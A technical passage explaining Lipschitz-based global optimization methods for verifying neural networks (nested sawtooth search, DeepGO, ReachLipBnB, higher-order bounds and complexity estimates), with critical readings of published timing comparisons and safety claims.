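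For example, let w(x, y) = |x − 0.3| + |y − x| on the unit square, where K = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant in the L1 norm. For any x, the inner minimum is at y = x, so Φ(x) = |x − 0.3|. If the inner minima were exact, the outer search would visit 0, 1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.55 as before. But each value of Φ now requires its own search over y. At x = 0 the inner function is 0.3 + y, and with K = 2 and an inner tolerance of 0.1, the search evaluates y = 0, 1, 0.25 and two more points before it stops. The search at x = 1 also takes five evaluations. The first outer lower bound therefore takes ten evaluations, compared with two for a function of one input.

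A problem with several inputs can also be reduced to one dimension by running a single search along a space-filling curve, a path that winds through the whole box. *Convergence conditions and numerical comparison of global optimization methods* (Grishagin, Israfilov and Sergeyev, 2018) compares this approach with nesting.

### How inner errors reach the outer bound

An inner search also stops at a tolerance, δ. For a given x, it returns a proved lower bound L(x) and the best value found, U(x), and the true Φ(x) lies between them. The user must choose which one to pass to the outer search.

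Passing U(x) to the outer search can make its lower bound false. In the one-input example with K = 1, the first low point was exactly 0, the true minimum of w. If both end values had been 0.05 too high, the formula would have given a "lower bound" of 0.05, which is above that minimum.

Ruan and colleagues deal with this by widening the bounds on the minimum. If every value of Φ may be wrong by δ in either direction, the true minimum lies between l − δ and u + δ. Each further level adds its own tolerance, so with a tolerance of ε at each of n levels, one for each input, a reported minimum can be wrong by nε.

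A simpler remedy is to keep both L(x) and U(x). The outer search builds its teeth from the lower bounds L(x) and takes the lowest U(x) as its best value. Each tooth then starts at or below the true Φ, so the outer lower bound is valid without any correction, however coarse the tolerances are. If the outer search runs until its lower bound is within its own tolerance of the lowest L(x), the final gap is at most that tolerance plus δ. The tolerances still add up across levels, so to get a final gap of 0.05 over eight inputs, one can give each level 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

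Inexact values need not slow the outer search much. Bouttier and colleagues prove that their bound on the number of evaluations has the same order as for exact values if the errors stay below a known limit, which is at most of the order of the tolerance. The inner searches take more work because they must reach a finer tolerance than the user asked for overall.

### The adaptive variant

Plain nesting uses much of its computation on unpromising values of x. In the two-input example, the inner minimum at x = 1 is 0.7, far above the overall minimum of 0, but the outer search cannot continue until the inner search has computed that value to within its tolerance.

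*Adaptive nested optimization scheme for multidimensional global search* (Gergel, Grishagin and Gergel, 2015) describes further drawbacks. Each inner search makes no use of information about the function from the others. The user must fix the inner searches' tolerances in advance and start over if these prove too coarse. A run that exceeds its time limit may have explored only part of the box.

Their adaptive scheme, on which DeepGO draws, keeps all the one-input problems open at once. Each iteration evaluates w a single time:

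1. Give every interval in every open problem a score that is high when the interval may contain low values.
2. Go to the problem with the highest-scoring interval and choose a new point there.
3. If inputs remain to be fixed, open a new problem for each of them and start at the middle of its interval. Then evaluate w.
4. If the value is lower than the one recorded in the parent problem, replace the recorded value, and continue upwards as long as this improves the minimum at the next level.

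For an interval of length d with values v₁ and v₂ at its ends, the score is

R = md + (v₂ − v₁)²/(md) − 2(v₁ + v₂),

where m is an estimate related to the steepness of the function. The score is closely related to the sawtooth. With exact values and m at least twice the best constant, −R/4 is never above the interval's true sawtooth low point. That fits the condition in Grishagin and Israfilov, who require m to exceed twice the Lipschitz constant to ensure convergence to the global minimum.

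In the two-input example, two evaluations at x = 1 show that the inner minimum lies between 0.2 and 0.7. An adaptive search can keep these bounds and tighten them only if that side of the box becomes the most promising. Gergel and colleagues report that the adaptive scheme was more efficient than plain nesting on well-known classes of test functions.

The scheme, as described, does not produce the proved bounds that verification needs. For an unfinished inner problem, it records the lowest value found so far, which may be well above that problem's minimum, so teeth built on such values are not proved lower bounds. The scheme also estimates m from sampled slopes, and it stops when an interval is short enough rather than when two proved bounds are close.

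A verifier can keep the proof valid by using a certified Lipschitz constant and passing each unfinished inner search's current lower bound and best value to the outer search. The outer sawtooth bound then holds however little work the inner searches have done. Ruan and colleagues state that the adaptive approach does not compromise convergence, but their proof covers only plain nesting.

### The two-input timings

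The DeepGO paper compares DeepGO's speed with that of two other tools on six ReLU networks, each with two inputs and one output. Ruan and colleagues trained the networks on data from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) and computed their output ranges with both inputs between 0 and 10, using a tolerance of 0.01.

Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues introduce, alternates between two steps. It climbs to a local maximum, then uses an integer program to check whether any input gives an output higher by at least a set tolerance. If none does, the local maximum plus the tolerance is a proved upper bound. Reluplex, the other tool, checks whether a given property of a ReLU network holds, so finding a range with it takes a series of queries that narrow the interval.

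| Network | Hidden layers × neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO | Sherlock time ÷ DeepGO time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-0 | 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s | 4.8 |
| N-1 | 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s | 2.4 |
| N-2 | 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | over 1 h | 6.8 s | 2.6 |
| N-3 | 1 × 500 | 7.6 s | over 1 h | 5.3 s | 1.4 |
| N-4 | 1 × 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | over 1 h | 1.8 s | 265 |
| N-5 | 6 × 250 | 9 min 48 s | over 1 h | 15.1 s | 39 |

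DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, and Ruan and colleagues claim a 36-fold improvement over Sherlock. That figure is the ratio of the two tools' average times, and the last two networks account for almost all of it. On the first four networks, Sherlock took 29.7 seconds in total and DeepGO took 13.5, a ratio of 2.2.

The claim of a nearly 100-fold improvement over Reluplex is based on comparing Reluplex's average time on the two networks it finished with DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks alone, Reluplex's total time is about 680 times DeepGO's.

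Neither ratio comes from running the tools side by side. The Sherlock and Reluplex times are copied from the Sherlock paper, and the conditions differed in at least four ways:

- **Machine:** Ruan and colleagues say that the earlier times came from a 23-core workstation, much more powerful than their own notebook. Dutta and colleagues did use such a workstation, but for a different experiment on random networks. They measured the times in question on a MacBook Pro with 3 cores and 8 GB of memory, half as much memory as the DeepGO notebook had.
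- **Tolerance:** Sherlock ran with a tolerance of 0.001, ten times finer than DeepGO's.
- **Input box:** Dutta and colleagues let both inputs range from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 10.
- **Networks:** Ruan and colleagues trained new networks on the earlier data, so even the weights were different.

A ratio of 2.2 could easily disappear in a fair test, but the ratio of 265 on the network with 1,000 neurons is too large for the choice of laptop to explain. It also fits how the two methods work. Sherlock's integer program has an on-or-off variable for every hidden neuron, so it can become much harder to solve as the network grows. DeepGO only evaluates the network, and its running time depends mainly on K and the shape of the function. DeepGO needed less time for the network with 1,000 neurons than for either network with 500.

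So the experiment supports the claim that DeepGO can handle wide networks with two inputs, but it does not provide a reliable speed-up factor. According to the code page by Ruan and colleagues, the program for this experiment sets K before the search starts. A proof requires this, and it also requires that the chosen K be valid.

### The image experiments

The second set of experiments used more inputs and larger networks. Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, with between 5 and 19 layers, to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks' accuracy on test images was between 95% and 99%. The researchers picked 20 images at random, two for each digit, and chose four groups of 8 pixels by hand. For each network, image and group, they let the 8 pixels take any brightness and computed the range of the network's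 output with a tolerance of 0.05, for a total of 7 × 20 × 4 = 560 analyses.

None of the seven networks was safe in every case. The sixth had the highest share of safe images. Changing two of the four pixel groups altered the label more easily than changing the other two, and this pattern was similar across the networks. These 560 results include the confidence range of 74.36% to 99.98% for a handwritten 0 and the seventh network's drop to 1.8% for a 9. On the same image of a 9, with the same pixels changed, the fourth network's confidence never fell below a reported 94.2%.

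Neither the long version of the paper nor the conference version by Ruan and colleagues reports how long any of these analyses took. This is a serious omission, because searching eight nested levels is much harder than searching two. If each one-dimensional search needed only ten evaluations, plain nesting over eight levels would run the network 100 million times to compute one bound. The program returned answers for 8 pixels, but the experiments give no basis for judging whether 10 or 12 would be practical.

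The image experiments also obtain K differently from the two-input ones. According to the code page, the program estimates K during the search, so the reported ranges are proved only if the estimates were large enough.

### How to read a verdict

DeepGO reports a range with a lower and an upper end. In the conference version, the definition of reachability (Definition 2) allows the lower end to be up to ε above the true minimum, so it may not be safe to rely on as a lower bound. The definition Zhang and colleagues use for DeepNNC allows the same error.

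The long version's definition is even weaker, presumably by mistake. It requires the lower end to be no more than ε below the true minimum but doesn't limit how far above the minimum it can be, so any large number would satisfy it. Dutta and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the reported interval to contain every possible output and each end to be within the tolerance of the true extreme.

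The description of the algorithm's output is also ambiguous. It defines y\* as the lowest height of the sawtooth, which is a proved lower bound, but then gives the output as w(y\*), as if y\* were an input. The value of w at any input is never below the minimum. The paper's figures show actual images at the lower ends of the ranges, which suggests that the reported numbers are values the network takes rather than sawtooth bounds.

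The difference can reverse a verdict. After five evaluations of |x − 0.3| with K = 2, the best value is 0.05 and the sawtooth lower bound is −0.075. With a tolerance of 0.125, the search stops there, and the conference definition allows it to report 0.05. Someone checking whether the function stays above 0.02 would conclude that it does, although it reaches 0. Reporting the lower bound instead would correctly leave the question open at that stage.

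Ruan and colleagues call the network "guaranteed to be safe" on the handwritten 0 because the reported minimum confidence, 74.36%, is above one half. The paper gives a single tolerance, ε = 0.05, and does not say whether it applies to the whole search or to each of the eight levels. If it applies to the whole search, the true minimum could be as low as 69.36%, and the verdict still holds. If it applies to each level, the errors can add up to 0.40, and the true minimum could be as low as 34.36%, which is too low to rule out another label.

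The fourth network's result for the 9 is more robust. Subtracting 0.40 still leaves its confidence above 54%, so no other label can overtake it. Both calculations assume K was valid.

For a safety claim, it is usually better to bound the margin directly. In their Theorem 2, Ruan and colleagues take the largest difference between any label's score and the predicted label's score, and call the network safe if the maximum of this difference over the box is at most zero. But the formula as printed includes the predicted label, whose difference from itself is always zero. The maximum for a safe network is then exactly zero, and a sawtooth upper bound on it stays slightly above zero however long the search runs. Leaving out the predicted label fixes this, because the maximum is then negative whenever the network is safe by some margin.

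If w is instead the correct label's score minus the highest rival score, a safety claim requires a proved lower bound that stays above zero after any necessary correction for inner errors. If a tool reports only a number that may be off by ε in either direction, the user should subtract ε before comparing it with zero. Demonstrating a violation, such as the seventh network's mistake on the 9, requires neither a tolerance nor a valid K.

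Comparisons between networks need a margin as well. Ruan and colleagues call one network more robust than another if its output range over the same box is narrower. Each end of a range can be wrong by ε, so the width can be wrong by 2ε and the difference between two widths by 4ε. At a total tolerance of 0.05, the computed widths must differ by more than 20 percentage points of confidence to prove the ranking. A narrower range also does not guarantee the correct label. If one network's confidence in the correct label stays between 30% and 45% and another's varies between 60% and 100%, the first has the narrower range, but only the second is sure to keep the correct label.

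## Splitting boxes with a bound from the centre point

A nested search needs many network evaluations before it can bound the whole box. ReachLipBnB instead handles all the inputs at once and bounds each box from a single evaluation at its centre.

### The centre bound

Suppose a box extends rᵢ from its centre c in dimension i. The corners are the points farthest from c, at a straight-line distance of

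R = √(r₁² + … + r_n²).

Suppose K is a valid L2 Lipschitz constant for w on a box with centre c, and every point of the box lies within R of c. Then w is at least w(c) − KR throughout the box, and this lower bound is called the centre bound. The minimum over the box lies between w(c) − KR and w(c), so evaluating w once, at c, locates the minimum to within KR. The search therefore reaches a tolerance of ε at the latest when every remaining box has R ≤ ε/K. Entesari and colleagues base their convergence proof on this fact.

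The smallest L2 Lipschitz constant of the nesting example, |x − 0.3| + |y − x| on the unit square, is √5, about 2.24. The function's value at the centre is 0.2 and R is 0.71, so the first lower bound is −1.38. Cutting the square into quarters and evaluating their centres raises the bound to −0.74. Doing the same to the quarter with the lowest bound raises the bound for the whole square to −0.34, after nine evaluations in total. The nested search took ten evaluations to get its first bound for the whole square, and that bound was −0.5 at best.

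### How ReachLipBnB searches

ReachLipBnB minimizes a weighted sum of the network's outputs, w(x) = d · f(x). The vector of weights d is called a direction. For each direction, the program works as follows:

1. Run LipSDP once to get a constant K that is valid on the whole starting box.
2. Evaluate w at the centre of every new box and compute the centre bound.
3. Update the best value found and the lower bound for the whole starting box.
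4. Stop if these two numbers are within ε of each other, or earlier if they already settle whether w stays at or above zero.
5. Discard every box whose centre bound is above the best value.
6. Halve the 512 boxes with the lowest bounds along their longest edges (or all the boxes, if fewer remain) and return to step 2.

Halving an edge that extends r from the centre lowers R² by ¾r², so cutting the longest edge shrinks R the most. But this rule ignores how strongly w depends on each input. One can instead try every edge and keep the split that gives the best bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) tested this on a problem with two inputs in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, a successor to ReachLipBnB. Trying every edge took 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.52 for cutting the longest, and produced slightly more boxes (714 compared with 679).

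An optional refinement gives each box the highest of three lower bounds: its own centre bound, the bound of its parent box, and the lowest centre bound among four sub-boxes. Keeping the parent's bound helps because a smaller box can have a worse centre bound than the box that contains it. For example, a square that extends 1 from its centre in each direction, with K = 1 and a value of 0 at the centre, has a centre bound of −1.41. If the function falls with slope 1 towards the centre of the right half, its value there is −0.5. The right half has R = 1.12, so its centre bound is −1.62.

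### Polygons and tilted boxes

If the minimum of d · f(x) is m, every output y satisfies d · y ≥ m. For a network with two outputs, all outputs therefore lie on one side of a line. Searching in several directions gives several lines, which together enclose the reachable set in a polygon.

Entesari and colleagues tried this on a network with 50 hidden neurons that computes the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, each between 60° and 120°. They enclosed its outputs in a polygon, once using four directions and once using 60 evenly spaced ones. Adding directions can tighten the polygon, but each one needs its own constant and its own search. Even with unlimited directions, the polygon can only approach the convex hull, the smallest set without dents that contains all the outputs, so if the outputs form a crescent, the polygon also covers the hollow.

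The four directions came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which sample points vary most and least. The result is a rectangle tilted to fit the samples, which can be much smaller than an upright one. If the outputs form a strip 0.02 wide along the diagonal of the unit square, an upright rectangle around them has an area of about 1, and a tilted one about 0.03.

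ReachLipBnB also uses tilted boxes to follow a controlled system over time. It runs PCA on simulated trajectories to choose the axes of the box for the next time step. It then runs two searches per axis to find the lower and upper limits of the next state, as for an upright box. Splitting boxes in tilted coordinates does not affect the centre bound, because rotation preserves straight-line distances.

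Unrepresentative samples can make the boxes larger than necessary but not invalid, because the limits come from the searches. For the boxes to be valid, the program must use the proved lower bound from each search as the limit and start each search from the whole current box. The published pseudocode, read literally, restores the full box only once per time step, so a search for the highest coordinate would begin with the boxes that survived the search for the lowest, and the maximum might already have been discarded. It also takes its initial best value from sampled next states as if they were current ones. Such a state can lie outside the current box, and its value may then be too low and make the search discard boxes it should keep.

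The tolerance ε applies to each step separately. Each side of the new box is within ε of its tightest possible position given the current box, but a smaller ε does not remove the wrapping effect.

### The double-integrator and quadrotor tests

The main test uses a double integrator, a model of an object whose acceleration is set by a controller, here a neural network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The state consists of the object's position and velocity. Following the system for five steps takes 20 searches, two for each of the two axes at every step. The table gives the average time for all 20 searches over 100 runs and the total number of branches, which are the boxes the searches create.

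| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 s, 1,100 branches | 1.20 s, 4,300 | 1.52 s, 8,800 |
| With refinement | 1.06 s, 500 | 1.57 s, 2,300 | 2.38 s, 5,200 |
| Network with a smaller constant | 0.95 s, 200 | 1.06 s, 1,500 | 1.23 s, 2,900 |

On the same problem, ReachLP took 0.89 seconds and ReachSDP took 2.01. ReachLP divides the input set using samples and passes linear bounds through the network, while ReachSDP solves a semidefinite program. Neither works to a preset tolerance. Entesari and colleagues plot the resulting sets but give no figures for their size, so the times alone do not show which method is better.

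From the loosest to the tightest tolerance, the number of branches rises eightfold, but the time rises by only about half. A fixed 0.91 seconds plus 0.07 milliseconds per branch fits the three standard times almost exactly. LipSDP probably accounts for most of the fixed time, since it took 0.8 seconds on a similar problem in Sharifi and Fazlyab's tests. At a tolerance of 0.1, the search itself would then take less than a tenth of the total time.

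Even at the tightest tolerance, searches created only about 440 boxes on average, fewer than the 512 that the program can halve in one round. A typical search therefore halved every remaining box in each round, so starting with the lowest bounds made no difference. The benefit of the refinement is lower memory use. It roughly halved the number of branches but increased the time, because each box needed extra evaluations.

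The network in the last row of the table was trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant. It needed between a fifth and about a third as many branches as the first network, but the total time fell by only 4% to 19% because part of that time is fixed. The second network is also a different controller, and Entesari and colleagues do not report either network's constant or how well the second one controls the system, so we cannot tell how much control performance, if any, was lost.

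The paper's largest test follows a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, for 12 steps. The state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, but the starting box is very thin, with widths of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 in position and only 0.0002 in each velocity. The velocities add less than a thousandth of a percent to R, so the first step is effectively a three-dimensional problem. The program would have to halve the longest edge nine times before it became shorter than a velocity edge. Later boxes can be thicker, because the control action depends on position and changes the velocities. The paper gives no running time for this test, so the test is weak evidence that the method can handle six dimensions.

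### Adding slope and curvature

The centre bound assumes w could fall as steeply as K permits in every direction. If the activation functions are smooth, like tanh, we can compute the actual slope at the centre and bound only how fast it changes. ReLU has a kink, so this does not work for ReLU networks.

Let gᵢ be the slope of w at c in dimension i. Let H be a limit on the curvature in the box, measured by the L2 norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. By Taylor's theorem, w differs from its linear approximation at c by at most ½H‖x − c‖². Each coordinate can move by at most rᵢ, so

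w(x) ≥ w(c) − Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ − ½HR².

We can go one step further by computing the second derivatives hᵢⱼ at the centre and using a limit T on the third derivatives:

w(x) ≥ w(c) − Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ − ½Σ|hᵢⱼ|rᵢrⱼ − ⅙TR²(r₁ + … + r_n).

Wei and colleagues call these the first-order and second-order bounds, and the centre bound the zeroth-order bound.

For example, let w(x) = tanh x on an interval around c = 1. The limits K = 1, H = 0.77 and T = 2 hold for every x. The table shows how far each bound lies below the true minimum.

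| Half-width of the interval | Centre bound | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.043 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.00055 | 0.00023 |
| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 0.0000064 | 0.00000023 |

Making the interval ten times narrower reduces the error by a factor of about 10 for the centre bound, 100 for the first-order bound and 1,000 for the second-order bound. On the widest interval, however, the second-order bound has the largest error.

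A theorem by Sharifi and Fazlyab implies that the first-order bound is at least as good as the centre bound when R ≤ 2(K − ‖g‖)/H, where ‖g‖ is the steepness at the centre. In the example, this holds up to a half-width of 1.5. If ‖g‖ = K, the limit on R is zero and the slope does not help. Their program therefore computes both bounds and keeps the better one.

With the first-order bound, a box can meet the tolerance once R shrinks to about √(ε/H), provided the program also evaluates the corner towards which w falls. For K = H = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this box is about 100 times as wide as the centre bound allows.

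### What the slope saves in practice

To find H, Sharifi and Fazlyab combine Lipschitz constants for parts of the network with the largest curvature of the activation functions. They compute the constants with a local version of LipLT, a fast method that splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder. LipLT multiplies the straight parts of neighbouring layers into a single matrix, which preserves some of the cancellation that is lost in the norm product. For the one-ramp network, LipLT gives the best constant, 1.

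They compared their method with ReachLipBnB on tanh controllers for the double integrator and the quadrotor, at a tolerance of 0.01. The table combines two of their experiments.

| Problem | Bound | Source of constants | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Centre | LipSDP | 1,900 | 0.95 s |
| Double integrator | First-order | LipLT | 600 | 0.40 s |
| Double integrator | First-order | LipSDP | 630 | 1.36 s |
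| Quadrotor | Centre | LipSDP | 4.89 million | 679 s |
| Quadrotor | First-order | LipLT | 0.93 million | 386 s |
| Quadrotor | First-order | LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s |

On the double integrator, the speed-up comes from replacing LipSDP rather than from using the slope. When both methods use LipSDP, the first-order method creates a third as many branches but takes longer. On the quadrotor, using the slope cuts the branches more than tenfold and the time to about a quarter when both methods use LipSDP. A tight constant also helps there, since LipSDP takes about 7 seconds but makes the run more than three minutes shorter than with LipLT.

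Sharifi and Fazlyab also report that their method completed a quadrotor test with obstacles on which ReachLipBnB exceeded its memory limit. They had set that limit at 20,000 active boxes. The coordinates of that many six-dimensional boxes take about 2 MB, so the failure does not show that ReachLipBnB would exhaust a computer's memory.

### Networks built for verification

Wei and colleagues use the zeroth-, first- and second-order bounds together to verify controllers. Alongside each controller, they train a network V to act as a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from the target state and decreases along every trajectory. They build each hidden layer of V so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and a scaling factor limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to at most a chosen γ. Explicit formulas then give H and T without solving an optimization problem.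 For the layer types they analyse, H grows linearly with the number of layers and T grows quadratically.

The search discards a box once its lower bound reaches zero and halves the others along their longest edge. It processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. The table compares running times with and without the higher-order bounds for three systems: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a robot arm.

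| System | State dimensions | Condition | Centre bound only | With higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | V is positive | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | V decreases | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | V is positive | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | V decreases | over 4 h | 13.3 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | V is positive | over 12 h | 9.05 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | V decreases | over 12 h | 9.53 h |

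In two dimensions the centre bound is faster than the higher-order bounds, because computing their extra derivatives takes more time than it saves. In four dimensions the higher-order bounds cut the search from more than four hours to seconds. The results for the arm also rely on interval propagation, which gave tighter local limits on the derivatives.

The decrease condition is harder partly because it involves the controller, a ReLU network with clipped outputs. The controller has no usable second derivative, so Wei and colleagues bound its change with a Lipschitz constant alone. That part of the error shrinks only in proportion to the box's width.

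They also ran α,β-CROWN, which passes bounds through the network, on versions of the problems adjusted in its favour. It took 2.59 seconds to prove that V is positive for the cart and pole, and 11.2 seconds for the arm. It checked the decrease condition in 4.39 seconds on the pendulum but failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems tested, so there is no timing comparison for the hardest cases.

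The program also accepts a condition when its bounds on the minimum are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the cart, a two-dimensional quadrotor and the arm, a success reached this way would not prove that V decreases near the target, because the required rate of decrease there is smaller than 10⁻⁶. The paper does not report which stopping rule ended each run.

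A smaller γ shortened the hardest searches. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 cut the arm's decrease check from 9.53 hours to 5.12. Wei and colleagues point out that part of such a gain can be illusory. Half of V is still a valid Lyapunov function, and halving V also halves K, so the centre bound discards exactly the same boxes when checking that V is positive. The only difference is that the fixed tolerance is twice as coarse relative to V. Some of the gain may still be real, because their limit on curvature falls by a factor of 2.8 when γ is halved. A very small γ also flattens V and makes the network harder to train.

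## How the work grows with the constant and the dimension

A user can estimate how much work a search will take before starting it. The estimate is highest for a flat function, because every part of the box then looks equally promising and the search has to refine all of them.

### Counting boxes for a flat function

Take one input first. If w has the same value at both ends of an interval of length d, the sawtooth lower bound dips Kd/2 below that value in the middle. The search can stop once the dip is at most ε, so no interval may be longer than 2ε/K. An input range of width D then takes

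KD/(2ε)

intervals. For K = 10, D = 1 and ε = 0.05, that makes 100. (On a flat function the search keeps halving its intervals, so it would actually end with 128.)

Nesting multiplies these counts. With eight inputs, each of the roughly 100 points at one level requires a search of about 100 points at the next, so the total can reach 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ evaluations. Because errors add up across the levels, a total tolerance of 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.00625 at each level, which raises the count to 800⁸, about 1.7 × 10²³.

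For the centre bound, let a be the slack, meaning how far the bound may lie below the value at the centre. A cube that extends r from its centre in each of n dimensions has its corners r√n away, so it needs Kr√n ≤ a. Covering a box with edges of length 1 takes

(K√n / 2a)ⁿ

such cubes. The table gives this count for K = 5 and a = 0.1. The times assume 0.07 milliseconds per box, the figure that fits the timings by Entesari and colleagues for a small two-input controller.

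| Inputs | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 0.09 s |
| 4 | 6.3 million | 7 min |
| 6 | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ | 43 days |
| 8 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,400 years |

A search that reaches these cubes by repeated halving also evaluates the larger boxes along the way, which roughly doubles the total.

Doubling K multiplies the count by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two inputs and 256 for eight, so a loose constant adds far more work in high dimensions. For example, five sigmoid layers make DeepGO's constant 32 times too large. On a flat function, this multiplies the count by about 1,000 with two inputs and about 10¹² with eight.

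If the box's edges differ in length, each input multiplies the work by its own factor, K√n/(2a) times the length of its edge. An input whose edge is shorter than the side of the required cube adds almost no work, as with the velocities in the first step of the quadrotor test.

No method that uses only K and the values of w can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose every evaluation so far has returned 0. If K is an L∞ constant, a dip of depth ε fits into a cube that extends ε/K from its centre in each direction, and the unit box holds about (K/2ε)ⁿ separate cubes. With fewer evaluations than cubes, at least one cube contains no evaluated point and could hide a dip. For K = 5, ε = 0.1 and eight inputs, there are about 1.5 × 10¹¹ cubes. A small ReLU network can produce exactly such a dip, so the argument applies to networks too. Bouttier and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Mladineo that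 the Piyavskii–Shubert search is already optimal in the worst case, so choosing the points more cleverly does not help.

### Why real searches are cheaper

When Entesari and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 on the double integrator, which has two inputs, their program created eight times as many boxes. The same change would multiply the number of boxes by 10,000 for a flat function.

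The search saves work because it never has to split some boxes. Let m be the minimum of w. Some remaining box always contains a point where w equals m, and the centre bound of that box is at most m. A search that always splits the box with the lowest bound therefore never splits one whose bound is above m. This means it splits a box with centre c and corners at distance R from c only when w(c) is within KR of m.

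Suppose first that the minimum is sharp, so that w rises from it with slope s in every direction, like a cone standing on its tip. The search then splits only boxes whose centres lie within KR/s of the minimum. This region shrinks in proportion to the boxes, so the search splits about the same number of cubes at every size. That number is the volume of the region divided by the volume of a cube, and it grows as (K/s)ⁿ:

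| K ÷ true slope | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 79 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 160 | 49,000 | 6.5 billion |

Each halving of the tolerance adds one more size of cube, so the total grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. With eight inputs, K = 5, a true slope of 2.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the search creates at most a few million boxes, compared with 6 × 10¹⁴ for a flat function. But if K were 25 for the same function, the search might have to split billions of cubes of a single size.

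A smooth minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, is harder. If w rises by ½h times the squared distance, the search splits boxes within √(2KR/h) of the minimum. This region shrinks more slowly than the boxes do, so their number keeps growing and the smallest ones dominate the cost. At the final size it is proportional to

(K² / hε)^(n/2).

Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 now multiplies the work by 10ⁿ, instead of 100ⁿ for a flat function. With h = 2, a minimum in the middle of the unit box, and K = 5, ε = 0.1 and eight inputs as before, the search needs about 2.5 × 10¹¹ cubes of the final size. That is 2,500 times fewer than for a flat function, but would still take about seven months at the rate above. The slope is zero at the minimum, so a single constant for the whole box is much too large there. Computing a new constant for each small box reduces this problem, and so does the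 first-order bound.

The double-integrator results look more like the sharp case. The first tenfold tightening added 3,200 boxes and the second added 4,500, whereas a smooth minimum with two inputs would have multiplied the count by about ten each time. This is probably because the minima lay at corners or edges of the input box, where a smooth function can still be sloping, which makes the minimum sharp.

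A wide safety margin also reduces the work. To prove w ≥ 0, the search can close a box as soon as KR is no larger than the value of w at its centre, so a margin ten times as wide reduces the number of cubes by a factor of 10ⁿ. With K = 5 and eight inputs, the search needs about 6 million cubes if w stays near 1 and 6 × 10¹⁴ if it stays near 0.1.

### One formula for all these cases

When the search closes a cube with value v at its centre, the edges of the cube can be up to 2v/(K√n) long. A region of volume 1 where w is near v therefore holds about (K√n/2v)ⁿ cubes. Adding this up over the box gives an estimate of the whole cost of proving w ≥ 0:

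(K√n / 2)ⁿ × ∫ dx / w(x)ⁿ.

When the goal is to find the minimum m to within ε, w(x) − m + ε replaces w(x) in the integral, up to a constant factor. A user can estimate the integral before starting by evaluating w at a few thousand random points and averaging the integrand. This estimate will often be too low because the rare points near the minimum contribute most and the sample may miss them.

The next table shows the integral for one input that ranges over an interval of length 1, with the minimum in the middle. The number of evaluations is roughly proportional to the integral.

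| Minimum | Gap at distance t | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | t | 12 | 22 |
| Smooth | t² | 95 | 990 |
| Flat | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Hansen, Jaumard and Lu proved an upper bound of this form in 1991 for the one-dimensional Piyavskii–Shubert search, and wrote that extending it to several dimensions appeared difficult. Bouttier and colleagues found a bound for any dimension in terms of how many well-separated points fit into the regions where the function is nearly optimal. Their bound grows at the same rate as the box counts above: the logarithm of 1/ε for a sharp optimum, (1/ε)^(n/2) for a smooth one and (1/ε)ⁿ for a flat function.

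*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) then proved that the integral itself describes the number of evaluations needed in any dimension. Its upper bound holds for an algorithm called c.DOO, which is in effect a centre-bound search. On a cube, c.DOO can cut each chosen box into 2ⁿ equal parts and bound each part from the value at its centre. Choosing the next box also takes little computation, and the total bookkeeping time over k evaluations is proportional to k log k. The sawtooth search in n dimensions has to find the lowest point of a far more complicated surface, and its running time probably grows as k to a power proportional to n. Bouttier and colleagues expect simpler, faster methods such as c.DOO to need more evaluations, by a constant factor.

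There is also a lower bound. Any method that proves its answer from K and evaluated values alone needs at least a constant times the integral, divided by a factor that grows like log(1/ε), evaluations. If a method stops earlier, some nearly optimal points have no evaluations near them. When K is larger than the best Lipschitz constant, the true function is less steep than K allows, which leaves room to add a narrow dip or bump around one of these points. The altered function has the same values at every evaluated point, so the method returns the same answer for it, and for at least one such alteration that answer is wrong by more than ε.

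This holds even for a method designed for one particular function. Every point of a constant function is a minimizer, so one evaluation finds the minimum, but proving that it is the minimum to within ε takes on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ evaluations.

The theorem requires K to exceed the best constant, and Bachoc and colleagues show that this condition matters. Let w(x) = −K‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1, so that K is exactly the best constant. Evaluating w at the centre proves that it never goes below −K, and any point on the surface attains that value, so two evaluations establish the minimum. If the known constant were even slightly larger, the bound from the centre would be too low and the search would have to examine the whole surface. With a single input, the lower bound on the number of evaluations holds even for the exact constant. Verifiers can rarely rely on having the exact constant, because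 certified constants are usually larger.

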